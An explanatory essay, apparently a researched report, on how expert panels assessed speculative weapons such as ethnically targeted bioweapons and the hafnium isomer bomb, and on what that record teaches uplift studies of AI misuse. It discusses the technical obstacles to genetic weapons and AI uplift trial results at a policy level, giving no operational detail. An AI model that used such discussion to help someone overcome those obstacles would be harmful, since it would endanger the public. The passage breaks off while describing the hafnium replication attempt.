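# How expert panels judged speculative weapons, and what their record teaches studies of AI misuse

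## Judging a weapon that does not exist

A feasibility judgement is an expert verdict on whether anyone could make a particular weapon work, who could do it, and by when. Governments ask for such verdicts when they have to plan against weapons nobody has seen, such as a germ that harms only one ethnic group, a bomb based on disputed nuclear physics, or a cyberattack that cripples a country. A false alarm draws money and attention away from real dangers, while a false reassurance leaves people exposed. Since the early 2020s, governments and AI companies have also asked whether an AI chatbot could help someone with little training make a weapon of a kind that already exists.

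Weinberger (2008) argues in *Scary Things That Don't Exist* that although anything may be possible in the future, some things are much more likely than others, and a panel's job is to tell them apart. People often dismiss such expert verdicts as worthless because experts have been wrong before, usually citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who doubted that anyone would extract energy from the atom. Weinberger replies that Rutherford spoke before the discovery of fission, and that physicists who followed the field afterwards were not surprised by the idea of a nuclear weapon.

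### Who sits on the panels

Much of the American record comes from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government. The National Academies have said that more than 6,000 experts serve on their committees each year, all unpaid. Federal agencies are the main sponsors, but a sponsor has no control over a study once the written task and the budget are final. Committees collect evidence in public meetings and deliberate in private. The National Academies then ask outside reviewers to judge whether the evidence in the draft supports its conclusions and whether the committee has kept to its task. The reviewers need not agree with the findings. The choice of members still matters. The watchdog group CSPI, which otherwise holds the Academies in high regard, has argued that a committee's make-up strongly influences its conclusions.

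JASON is smaller and more secretive. Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 scientists, mostly eminent academics with top-secret clearances, who spend six weeks each summer in California on technical questions from five to ten government agencies. JASON chooses its own members. When DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told it to admit three people around 2001, JASON refused and lost the source of nearly half its budget, until another Pentagon office stepped in. The Pentagon tried to drop the group again in 2019, but Congress directed the department to keep consulting it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. This independence is valuable, but half to three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified, so outsiders can check only part of its record.

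Other judgements come from medical associations, legislatures and think tanks. Medical associations issue warnings on their own initiative, as the British Medical Association did about ethnically targeted weapons. Legislatures set up temporary commissions, whose reports are meant for the public as well as for officials. Think tanks often work for clients. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the American think tank RAND to measure how far AI helps people with cyberattacks. AI also has a kind of standing international panel. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

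These bodies use four main methods. A committee debates until it agrees on a text, which is good for combining disciplines but can hide how far the members disagreed. An expert survey keeps the disagreement visible because each person gives a separate estimate before the organisers combine them. However, it produces no new facts, and estimates from experts who have read the same papers are not independent. In a war game, participants play attackers and defenders, as they did in a 2002 exercise on a cyberattack against the United States. A game can expose problems of planning and coordination, but its result depends on what the designers decide in advance an attack can achieve. In an experiment, researchers either try to reproduce a disputed physical effect or, as in a 2025 laboratory trial with AI, give people a harmless stand-in task and count how many complete it.

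### Four questions that are often run together

A panel may be asked whether the laws of nature allow a weapon (physical possibility), whether a given actor could make and use it (capability), whether that actor would want to (intent), or how much damage its use would cause (harm). People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

JASON's work on the rail gun, a gun driven by electric current, shows that a weapon can be physically possible but still out of reach. The group found that such a gun could shoot projectiles farther and faster than conventional artillery. But making it small enough for a tank would have required "too many miracles", as Finkbeiner put it, and the Pentagon ended the army's programme.

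Officials can also misjudge an adversary's intent. In the 1960s, low-level microwaves were hitting the US embassy in Moscow, and some American officials feared a Soviet mind-control project. The Pentagon spent about four years secretly researching how microwaves affect behaviour. Investigators eventually attributed the signal to eavesdropping, Weinberger recounts. JASON later urged defence officials to add motivation to their scheme for evaluating weapons of mass destruction, according to Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns*.

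The clearest definitions of threat and risk come from a 2018 National Academies study of synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms), requested by the US Department of Defense. The committee defined a threat as capability together with intent, and risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. It had no access to intelligence about actual groups, so it stated that its work was not a threat assessment and that it could not fully estimate the likelihood of harm. It also noted that earlier judgments conflicted. The Director of National Intelligence had listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in 2016, while sceptics held that natural germs might be easier to use and just as effective. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a technique can work and still give an attacker little advantage over natural germs.

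A simple formula brings the questions back together. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

Intent mostly determines the number of attempts, and capability mostly determines the chance of success. If the weapon is physically impossible, that chance is zero and the other terms do not matter. Anterola and colleagues isolate AI's contribution by calculating the risk with and without AI and taking the difference. That difference may come from more attempts, a higher chance of success or worse damage, so a study that measures only the chance of success misses a good part of the risk.

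### What uplift means

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with AI over what the same person could do without it. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so an uplift study compares people who have AI with a control group of similar people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance so that they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, and 15 of the studies were randomized controlled trials.

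The word "uplift" can mislead. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. Organisations also use it differently, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents. RAND researchers have applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reserved it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Two "uplift" figures may therefore not be comparable.

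AI studies concentrate on capability because AI might plausibly change how many people are able to make a weapon. Physical possibility is rarely in dispute, since the weapons that worry governments are mostly of known kinds. Experimenters cannot study intent directly, because no laboratory can recruit a fair sample of would-be mass murderers. Capability is also where developers have been least able to give assurances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A large gain in a trial is still not a forecast of an attack, which also depends on intent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes this point, and argues that the measure of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk, with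 success recorded at several key points in the process.

### A chain of stages

Measuring at several points is useful because failure at any stage can end a weapons project. The people involved have to plan, obtain what they need, make something that works and use it. If every stage is necessary, the chance of overall success is the chance of passing the first stage multiplied by the chance of passing each later stage, given success in all the earlier ones.

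Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and assume for now that success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at the others. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. If a new tool raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5.6%.

| Chance at each of the five stages | Overall chance |
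|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3.1% |
| 90% at one, 50% at four | 5.6% |
| 90% at all five | 59% |
| 90% at four, 5% at one | 3.3% |
| 100% at four, 5% at one | 5% |
| 90% at four, 50% at one | 33% |

The move from 3.1% to 5.6% is a relative gain of 80% and an absolute gain of 2.5 percentage points. A reader who sees only one of these figures will easily form the wrong impression.

The lower half of the table shows a bottleneck, the stage that most limits success. A project with four easy stages and one at 5% has nearly the same overall chance of success as a project with five stages at 50% each. Perfecting all four easy stages raises that chance only to 5%, because a project can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest stage. Raising the hard stage to 50% multiplies the overall chance by ten. An AI model could therefore make more difference by helping modestly with the hard stage than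 by performing impressively on all the others.

### When the stages are not independent

Real stages are seldom independent. A well-known case of wrongly assuming that they are is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* objected that the assumption of independence is generally not valid. Each hurdle Trump cleared was evidence of a strength that would help him clear the next. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* pointed out that by the time he had cleared four, the original reasoning implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets stood at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

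The same thing happens with attackers of mixed ability. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. The average pass rate at the first stage is 50%, as before. But most of the groups that pass are skilled, so the rate rises to 82% at the second stage and climbs towards 90% after that. The overall chance of success is almost 30%, roughly ten times the figure for independent stages. Multiplication is still the right method, provided each number is the pass rate among the groups that reach that stage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages and does not adjust the odds at each stage to the type of attacker.

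Dependence between stages can also make help less effective than it looks. Suppose an AI tool raises unskilled groups' chance of passing the first stage from 10% to 90% but doesn't help them with later stages. The average pass rate at the first stage rises from 50% to 90%, the same improvement as in the earlier example, but the overall chance of success barely rises from 30% because the unskilled groups still fail later.

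*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND experiment that assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack chain. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains, and the differences in complete successes were mostly not statistically significant. There could still be a real effect too small for the trial to detect, and newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

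Two further complications have the opposite effect and can lead an analyst to underestimate the risk. First, a stage can be done well or badly, not just passed or failed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of an attacker's preparatory research, which can hardly fail outright but whose quality affects every later step. Help at the start may therefore be worth more than the arithmetic for a single stage suggests. Second, attackers often have alternatives, so an analyst who considers only one route will overestimate a weapon's difficulty. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of getting through it is 75%. The chance of getting through five such stages is 24%, compared with 3% if each had only one route.

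### Scoring a judgement afterwards

A feasibility judgement can later be scored in one of four ways. It was overblown if it made a threat seem nearer, more likely or larger than it proved to be. It was complacent if it dismissed or played down a threat that proved real or arrived sooner than the panel expected. It was borne out if later evidence agreed with it, and it remains undecided if the evidence cannot settle the matter. A panel can be right by luck, so its reasoning should be assessed separately from the outcome.

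A claim must have a date or some content that others can check to be scored as anything but undecided. Headlines have announced the coming of laser weapons since the 1970s, and a headline with no end date can never be proved wrong. Major General George Keegan, a former head of US Air Force intelligence, made a claim that could be checked when he warned in the late 1970s that the Soviet Union was developing a beam weapon against nuclear warheads at a site in Kazakhstan. Weinberger reports that the site turned out to have nothing to do with lasers and that there had been no breakthrough, so the warning was overblown.

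Forecasts stated as probabilities need more care to judge. In 2008 a US commission said it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission did not show how it derived this forecast. The forecast can be scored because it has a deadline. But a forecaster who gives events a 55% chance should expect to be wrong nearly half the time, so one miss is only weak evidence against the method.

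The hardest evidence to weigh is the absence of an attack. Suppose that a certain attack is possible and has a 3% chance of happening in any year. The chance of twenty years passing without one is then 54%, so such a period would not even double the odds that the attack was impossible all along. But it would all but rule out a claim that the attack had an even chance every year, because twenty years without one would then be a one-in-a-million event. The absence of an attack can therefore refute a forecast of imminent disaster while providing very little evidence about feasibility. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had the capability for a biological attack for decades. *What rough beast* (2009) notes that both countries produced and stockpiled biological weapons but never used those stockpiles.

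Statistics offer limited help because very large attacks are so rare. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) names two basic technical problems, the thin historical record and the lack of proven models of how such events come about. JASON concluded in *Rare Events* (2009), a study for the Department of Defense, that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have never occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated one. A firm score usually has to come from other evidence, such as a failed attempt to repeat an experiment, the opening of a secret archive, or a trial in which people try to do the thing in question. Where a warning led to new defences and no attack followed, even this evidence may leave the judgement undecided.

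## Ethnically targeted biological weapons

An ethnically targeted biological weapon would be a germ or toxin that harms one ethnic group and largely spares everyone else. There is no public evidence that anyone has made one, but experts have warned for more than fifty years that such a weapon might be close, and some gave dates. Judging those warnings fairly requires checking the experts' original claims, which were often more cautious than the newspaper reports about them.

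### A warning in an army journal

In November 1970 Military Review, the journal of the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, published "Ethnic Weapons" by Carl Larson, who headed the department of human genetics at the University of Lund in Sweden. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons a year earlier, and Larson wrote mainly about chemical agents. He argued that populations differ genetically in how they react to some substances, and that an aggressor might exploit these differences. He wrote that a new generation of weapons "seems to be growing" out of research in East and West, and called his inferences "barely extrapolations" from observed genetic differences and research already under way.

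The excerpts from Larson's article that critics later reprinted contain no date for an ethnic weapon. *Race Control Forth Coming?*, a newspaper item about the article, presented his argument as a prediction that military powers around the world would soon perfect such weapons.

Larson said he had meant his article as a warning. In *Ethnic Weapons*, Fischer and Meier (1971) printed his defence beside a shortened version of the article in the left-wing magazine Science for the People. Larson called chemical warfare criminal and said he saw no other way to bring the development into the open so that civilian and military authorities could refuse it. Fischer and Meier replied that nobody could read the article as a warning, because Larson had never explained why the methods he described were morally or militarily undesirable. They noted that an army colonel had written to the journal praising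 the article and hoping for more discussion of its military implications.

Fischer and Meier then made their own unsupported inference about a $28 million research institute that the army was building in San Francisco. The army had described the institute's purpose in several ways, mostly as the study of tropical and skin diseases. Opponents believed that it would specialise in ethnic weapons. Fischer and Meier cited its sealed laboratories and security clearances, and asked whether it was a coincidence that the army had chosen the area with the country's highest concentration of people of Asian descent. But one would also expect sealed laboratories at an institute for infectious diseases. The accusation drew support from a published speculation, although nobody had shown that an ethnic weapon could work.

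### The British Medical Association sets a date

The British Medical Association (BMA), the professional body of British doctors, put a date on the forecast in 1997, before it had investigated the subject. On 1 July it announced at its annual conference that it would investigate genetic weapons, which was expected to take another twelve months. Laurance (1997) reported in *Genetic weapons to provide force for high-tech ethnic war*, for The Independent, that the association said such weapons did not exist but could be available in five to ten years. Vivienne Nathanson, the BMA's head of science and ethics, said the investigation would look at whether genetic weapons were feasible and how to control or stop them.

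Disarmament Diplomacy's *UK Doctors Warn of Genetic Weapons* (1997) described the announcement as the release of a report, so its readers could easily have mistaken a question still to be investigated for a finding. The British government was more careful. Two weeks later, the minister John Battle said in answer to a parliamentary question that these weapons did not exist and that the BMA had commissioned an investigation into whether there could be any threat (Hansard, 1997).

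Nathanson reasoned from medicine, where scientists expected to produce the first genetically targeted drugs within five years. She said nobody had been able to tell her why similar drugs with a harmful effect would not be possible in the same time.

This argument puts the burden of proof on doubters, but a lack of known objections is weak support for a date. It also treats a weapon as a drug with the opposite effect. After years of trials on volunteers, a doctor can test a patient's genes, give the drug to that patient alone and watch what happens. An attacker would have to reach many people whose genes nobody had tested, and would have no trials to learn from. Most objections experts raised later concern these differences.

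### The report of 1999 and its headlines

The investigation led to a book, *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, by Malcolm Dando of Bradford University's department of peace studies. The BMA launched it in January 1999. Arthur (1999), in *Germ warfare `could target ethnic groups'*, opened with a warning that such weapons could become reality within ten years, but later added that the panel considered them only a theoretical possibility at present. The Irish Times' *Genetic biological weapons predicted* also opened with the ten-year figure, then gave the experts' estimate for early versions as five to ten years.

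The two statements are compatible because "a theoretical possibility" means only that such a weapon is physically possible. Saying that one could exist "within ten years" also requires evidence that somebody could overcome the practical obstacles by then.

Nathanson told reporters that the panel's members had begun very sceptical, believing such weapons could not be made, and had concluded after examining the research that they might be possible. This change of mind deserves some weight, because sceptics who change their minds are better witnesses than people who believed from the start. But concluding that the weapons might be possible does not support any particular date, and the BMA's figure of five to ten years dates from before the inquiry began.

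An opinion piece in Times Higher Education went further than the news reports. It cited Nathanson's remark that one could imagine a weapon aimed at either the Hutu or the Tutsi in Rwanda, and described such weapons as "expected to be feasible". That is a much stronger claim than the BMA's. Someone who thinks a weapon has a 5% chance of existing within ten years can honestly say that it could exist by then, but "expected" suggests that it probably will.

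Nature (2001) reported that most experts thought the hype about bioengineered weapons still outweighed the threat, and that they wanted conventional biological agents to remain the main concern. They were judging engineered weapons as a whole. An ethnic weapon would be one of the harder kinds to make, since it would have to harm some people and spare others.

### "Approaching reality"

Dando wrote a second report for the BMA in October 2004, which the monitoring group Statewatch summarised in *UK: BMA warns that "ethnic weapons" are approaching reality*. The 1999 report had found such weapons theoretically possible, but the BMA warned in 2004 that the science needed to target ethnic groups "is now approaching reality". Nathanson said the situation was arguably worse than five years earlier.

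Dando's new evidence came from research on the human genome, which had shown that some small genetic differences are considerably more common in some populations than in others. He argued that scientists could now identify genes that were more common in certain groups. Statewatch noted that many experts doubted whether suitable "ethnic" genes existed. Both positions can be right, because a gene that is more common in one group is usually present in others too.

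Statewatch also repeated older allegations that apartheid South Africa had tried to develop a weapon that would kill only black people, and that Israel was close to completing one against Arabs. The allegation about Israel came from a 1998 Sunday Times report. Geneticists doubted it at the time, and the New York Post reported that its likely source was a work of fiction by an Israeli academic. Even if such allegations were true, they would mainly be evidence of intent, because a government can spend money for years on a weapon that does not work.

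Accounts of the BMA report in 2004 differed in how much they emphasized ethnic weapons. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists urge governments to address biological weapons* (2004) did not mention ethnic targeting. It covered other engineered agents, an ethical code for scientists and the coming review of the treaty that bans biological weapons.

By this time the warnings no longer specified a number of years. Jacques Forster, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in 2005 that the ability to target an ethnic group was "probably not far off", citing "countless independent and governmental experts". *Is all fair in biological warfare?*, a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, opened with the claim that advances in genetics "may soon make possible" such weapons. The organisations issuing these warnings may have been relying on one another or on the same few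 specialists, so a long list of warnings does not necessarily show broad agreement.

### Two American assessments

The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) took up the question in a short passage within a long report on the economic use of biology. The committee did not begin with the speed of genetics. It asked what an attacker would need, and listed three requirements:

- genetic sequences that the intended targets share,
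- the absence of those sequences in everybody else, and
- a biological mechanism that causes disease only where the sequences are present.

The committee saw the most progress on the first. Forensic science can identify individuals by their DNA, and ancestry tests sort people into groups with shared ancestors. The committee was less certain that these groups match the ones an attacker might want to target, which could be racial, ethnic, national, political or ideological. A DNA sequence that is more common in one group may also occur outside it, and so may identify more people than the attacker intended. Building a mechanism that could recognise the sequence and respond to it would pose further technical challenges.

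The committee concluded that such a weapon posed several technical difficulties, but that the field would need continual monitoring because knowledge of the genome was growing fast and new biotechnologies kept lowering barriers. It gave no year by which such a weapon might become feasible, and added in a footnote that discussing genetic weapons did not imply that they were "even technically feasible yet".

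Pilch, Luster and colleagues (2021) went into more depth in *Scientific Risk Assessment of Genetic Weapon Systems*. At the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, they spent a year studying whether China or Russia could turn precision medicine (treatment fitted to a patient's genetic profile) into a weapon against Americans. They wrote a technical report from sources in several languages. A group of experts from industry and universities then reviewed it, answered a set of questions and debated the main points.

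Pilch and colleagues judged that targeting one population while excluding others was a significant technical challenge, and that problems of delivery and testing considerably reduced the current threat. They expected the barriers to erode, and wrote that this might change the outlook in the long term, defined as "5-15 years and beyond". They found considerable relevant capability in Chinese biotechnology and less in Russia, though Russia had openly expressed interest in genetic weapons since 2012. The National Academies' 2018 definition of a threat requires both capability and intent, so neither China's capability nor Russia's interest is enough by itself to establish one.

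### Why a common marker is rarely a specific one

The best-developed objection to ethnic weapons comes from population genetics. A genetic marker is a stretch of DNA that varies between people and that a test can detect. An ethnic weapon would need a marker that most of the target population carries and hardly anyone else does. Pilch and colleagues found that the more common a marker is in a population, the less likely it is to be confined to that population.

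People move and have children with their neighbours, so a marker that is common in one population has usually spread to the populations nearby. A marker that has stayed within one population is often rare even there.

The following invented percentages show the pattern. Suppose populations A, B and C are equally large, B lives next to A, and C lives far away.

| | Carriers in population A | Carriers in neighbouring B | Carriers in distant C |
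|---|---|---|---|
| A common marker | 80% | 65% | 30% |
| A specific marker | 4% | 0.5% | 0% |

Most people in A carry the common marker, but more than half of its carriers (95 out of every 175) live in B or C. Only one in nine carriers of the specific marker lives outside A, but 96% of the people in A don't have it. Pilch and colleagues considered whether combining markers would solve the problem and concluded that it would probably reduce the share of the target population affected, so the trade-off between coverage and specificity would remain.

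This objection applies most strongly to the examples that made the idea frightening. Ethnic wars are often fought between neighbours, as in Rwanda, and neighbours are the most likely to share markers. In 1997 Nathanson suggested that if 90% of an enemy had blue eyes and blond hair and were over six feet tall, that could be the cluster to look for. An army fighting such an enemy would probably have many people with the same features in its own ranks, and there would certainly be many among its neutral neighbours. Pilch and colleagues thought that the ethnic diversity of the United States had a protective effect that largely undermined the strategic value of a genetic weapon.

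They acknowledged that the data were incomplete. Better data might reveal markers that separate populations more cleanly than the ones known today. But collecting more data would not change who carries a marker, and centuries of migration have already mixed the populations.

### Delivery and testing

Even with a perfect marker, an attacker would still need a way to deliver the weapon. Pilch and colleagues noted that genetic treatments require physical contact with the patient or the patient's tissues, and are often inefficient even then. Medical researchers have good reason to improve delivery, and investors fund their work, but delivering a treatment to many people at once, at a distance or without direction, has little medical benefit. So although peaceful research might solve the problem of reading genomes, it is unlikely to solve the attacker's delivery problem by accident.

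A developer also could not test the weapon beforehand on a representative sample of the target population, so the outcome of an attack would remain uncertain. Pilch and colleagues concluded that this made such a weapon a high-risk investment for a state that has other means of attack. They recommended that the United States watch for work on delivery at scale and for tests on representative populations, because neither has much peaceful use. Either would be a better warning sign than general progress in genetics.

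These obstacles help to explain why the predicted date kept moving. In 1997 and 1999 the BMA pointed to gene therapy and the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA. The genome project succeeded, and reading DNA became cheap, at about $1,000 per genome in 2020 and falling rapidly, according to the National Academies. But the bottleneck was in other stages. Pilch and colleagues judged that designing and writing genetic code demands more than reading it, and a weapon must also be delivered and tested. The forecasters seem to have assumed that the whole project would move as fast as its fastest stage.

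The same caution applies to AI, which Pilch and colleagues listed among the technologies that may erode the barriers. They expected AI to help researchers find associations between genetic data and other large data sets, which again mainly helps with choosing a target.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores the dated claims separately from the claim of possibility in principle.

| Claim | Period named | Score |
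|---|---|---|
| Press version of Larson's article: military powers will soon perfect ethnic weapons | "soon" | Overblown |
| BMA, 1997: could be available in five to ten years | 2002–2007 | Overblown |
| BMA panel, 1999: early versions could exist in five to ten years | 2004–2009 | Overblown |
| BMA, 2004: the science is approaching reality | none | Undecided, but looks overblown |
| National Academies, 2020: many difficulties, needs monitoring | none | Borne out so far |
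| Pilch and colleagues, 2021: barriers likely to erode | 2026–2036 and beyond | Undecided |
| Possible in principle | none | Undecided |

The scores for 1997 and 1999 rest on later expert findings rather than on the absence of an attack. Experts who examined the question more than a decade after 1999 still found the main obstacles in place. The BMA's phrase "could be available" states only a possibility, but it implies that the obstacles might be overcome by 2007 or 2009, and nothing in the later assessments suggests that they nearly were. Evidence of a secret programme could still overturn this verdict, since Pilch and colleagues worked from published material and expert opinion.

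Forecasts made in 1997, 1999 and 2021 each put the earliest date five years away. The 2021 forecast differed in that Pilch and colleagues predicted weaker barriers, not a finished weapon. Their period began only in September 2026 and has no end because of the words "and beyond", so that part of the forecast can hardly be proved wrong. A more useful forecast would have named an observable step, such as a published advance in delivery, and a year by which to expect it.

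Neither American assessment identified a law of nature that would make ethnically targeted weapons impossible. The trade-off between common and specific markers suggests that a weapon may never be able to hit most of one ethnic group and spare its neighbours. A cruder weapon, which would harm more bystanders and have an uncertain effect, is harder to rule out. Pilch and colleagues thought that targeting the majority of a population might be possible if the attacker accepted some harm to others.

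### Was the warning still useful?

Nathanson and Dando openly wanted to change policy. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons, had no way to check whether its members obeyed it, and the BMA wanted one. Nathanson argued that governments must ban a technology's use as a weapon before the technology spreads around the world. She said in 1999 that once weapons exist, governments may be reluctant to give them up and terrorists certainly will be.

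This is a reasonable argument for warning early. If preparation takes many years and costs little compared with the possible harm, even a small chance of a terrible weapon can justify preparing, and it matters less if the predicted date is wrong by ten or twenty years. Doctors also had a reason of their own to speak up, since the research that worried them was medical.

The warning could have prevented the weapon and so made its own forecast wrong, but the BMA's chosen remedy cannot explain the missed dates, because governments had not adopted it. In 2004 the BMA was still asking for adequate verification, and Dando criticised the United States for its reluctance to accept a multilateral approach. The warning may have strengthened scientists' aversion to such work, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

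The BMA's case did not depend on the ethnic weapon either. The National Academies pointed out that such a weapon would already have violated the convention, and the lack of verification mattered for ordinary germs too. The BMA could have made the same demand without forecasting a date. The date brought headlines, but it also gave later readers a forecast to hold against the organisation, and the headlines made a remote possibility familiar to people with other purposes.

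### Accusations since 2022

Governments have since used the idea against one another. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories there were working on biological weapons, and its defence ministry suggested that one aim was to target particular ethnic groups. In October 2023, China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned of genetic weapons that could kill people of a chosen race.

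The Russian allegations returned in June 2026, and the US government unintentionally helped revive them. On 12 June Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence, released what her office described as evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reported that, according to the office, these laboratories studied pathogens, some of them dangerous. Many public health laboratories do the same. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found no reference to 120 laboratories or American funding in the declassified material.

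A day after the release, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty ran an article by Korobko (2026), *Вирус против славян и китайцев?* ("A virus against Slavs and Chinese?"). According to Orlova (2026), in *Russia Regurgitates Ukraine Biolab Claims With New Wartime Documents*, within a week Russia was claiming that new documents proved Ukraine had breached the convention, which Ukraine and Western governments denied. The claim that a laboratory that studies germs is making a weapon that selects its victims by ancestry needs separate evidence, and neither the American announcement nor the Russian headline gave any.

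InternetUA's *Китай може перетворити генетичні дані американців на біозброю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 30 November, summarised an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The foundation warned that China could use Americans' genetic data for military biotechnology, possibly including biological weapons. It cited the Chinese company BGI's participation in more than a dozen studies with the Chinese military, and Chinese firms' access to American data through company purchases and research partnerships. This evidence shows access and military interest, but not that anyone has overcome the problems of specificity, delivery or testing.

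Governments can already use genetic data to harm an ethnic group without a weapon. The National Academies' 2020 report described how the Chinese government had used genetic sequencing, under the guise of health tests, to identify Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and place them in re-education camps. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security added three companies, including BGI Genomics, to a list of firms it links to forced labour in Xinjiang, the Uighurs' home region.

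## The hafnium bomb

The case for a hafnium bomb rested on one laboratory result, which other physicists could try to repeat, whereas no single experiment could have settled the argument over ethnic weapons.

The nucleus of hafnium-178m2, a rare form of the metal hafnium, holds extra energy that it gives off slowly as gamma rays. Physicists call such a long-lived state a nuclear isomer. Half of any sample decays in 31 years, but a bomb would have to release the energy in an instant.

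In 1998 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues aimed a second-hand dental X-ray machine at less than a millionth of a gram of the isomer. In January 1999 they reported in Physical Review Letters, a leading physics journal, that the X-rays had raised the sample's gamma-ray output at two energies by a few per cent. They concluded that weak X-rays could trigger the release of much more energetic gamma rays.

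### Why physicists doubted the result

Within weeks the journal received three critical comments. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the critics pointed out that the nuclei would have had to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than nuclear theory predicted. They left open a small possibility that the surrounding electrons had somehow helped.

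The data were also weak. The extra gamma rays were less than three standard deviations above the background. A chance fluctuation of nearly that size is rare in one measurement but more likely to turn up when researchers look at many gamma-ray energies. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman recalls that the X-rays seemed to weaken almost as many gamma-ray signals as they strengthened.

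A surprising claim needs stronger evidence than an expected one. Suppose a physicist gives such a claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, then sees data that are a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The chance rises to only about 1%, which is far too low to plan a weapon around but could easily justify a second experiment.

### What the Pentagon saw in it

Collins told a Pentagon panel that a golf ball filled with the isomer would hold as much energy as ten tons of explosive. DARPA's budget request put the isomer's energy at 10,000 times that of TNT, gram for gram. Hazi (2006), in *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers*, gave estimates about twenty times higher than DARPA's. By any of these figures, the isomer holds more energy per gram than ordinary explosives but less than the material in a nuclear bomb. The air force also hoped it could power aircraft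 that would fly for long periods without refuelling.

Some of the plans made little sense even if the physics was right. Zimmerman heard of a proposed five-pound hand grenade with the force of two kilotons of TNT, which others later reduced to two tons, and nobody could explain to him how the soldier who threw it would survive.

The supporters also argued that a hafnium bomb would not count as a nuclear weapon, because it would use neither fission nor fusion, and that the United States could therefore test it despite the test-ban treaties. State Department lawyers called this nonsense, but the argument gave the department's arms control staff a reason to get involved.

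### Zimmerman's questions to JASON

Zimmerman was about to become chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which soon became part of the State Department. He suspected that the bomb was impossible, but he worried about repeating the mistake of Admiral Stanford Hooper, who had dismissed the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1939 when Fermi asked the US Navy to fund work on fission explosives. In 1999 he therefore asked JASON to check his instinct. His questions included these:

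- By what physical mechanism does Collins claim that the X-rays speed up the decay?
- Is that mechanism consistent with what physicists already know about atoms and nuclei?
- Did the Dallas experiment really show a faster decay?
- Is anyone likely to be able to produce useful quantities of the isomer within 20 years, and how?
- Is a practical way of making large numbers of the nuclei release their energy almost at once likely within 20 years?

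Zimmerman writes that the answer to all his questions was "no". That can't literally answer the first question, so he presumably meant that JASON found no credible mechanism.

JASON's own words about the experiment, as quoted in Physics Today, were more measured. After hearing from two of the paper's authors, the panel called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". It proposed a definitive test with a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays. The panel was firmer about the bomb. It said that even if each release of energy could set off the next, the material would break apart too early and the explosion was "guaranteed to fizzle". So the weapon could fail even if Collins was right about the X-rays.

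### Two attempts to repeat the experiment

A team from three US national laboratories took up JASON's proposal, with funding from the Department of Energy. John Becker of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led the work at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where the X-ray beam was about 100,000 times as intense as the one from Collins's machine. In Livermore's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001), Becker said the team had been trying to verify the claim because such a significant finding deserved to be repeated. If the effect was real, the signal should have been enormous, but the team detected none.

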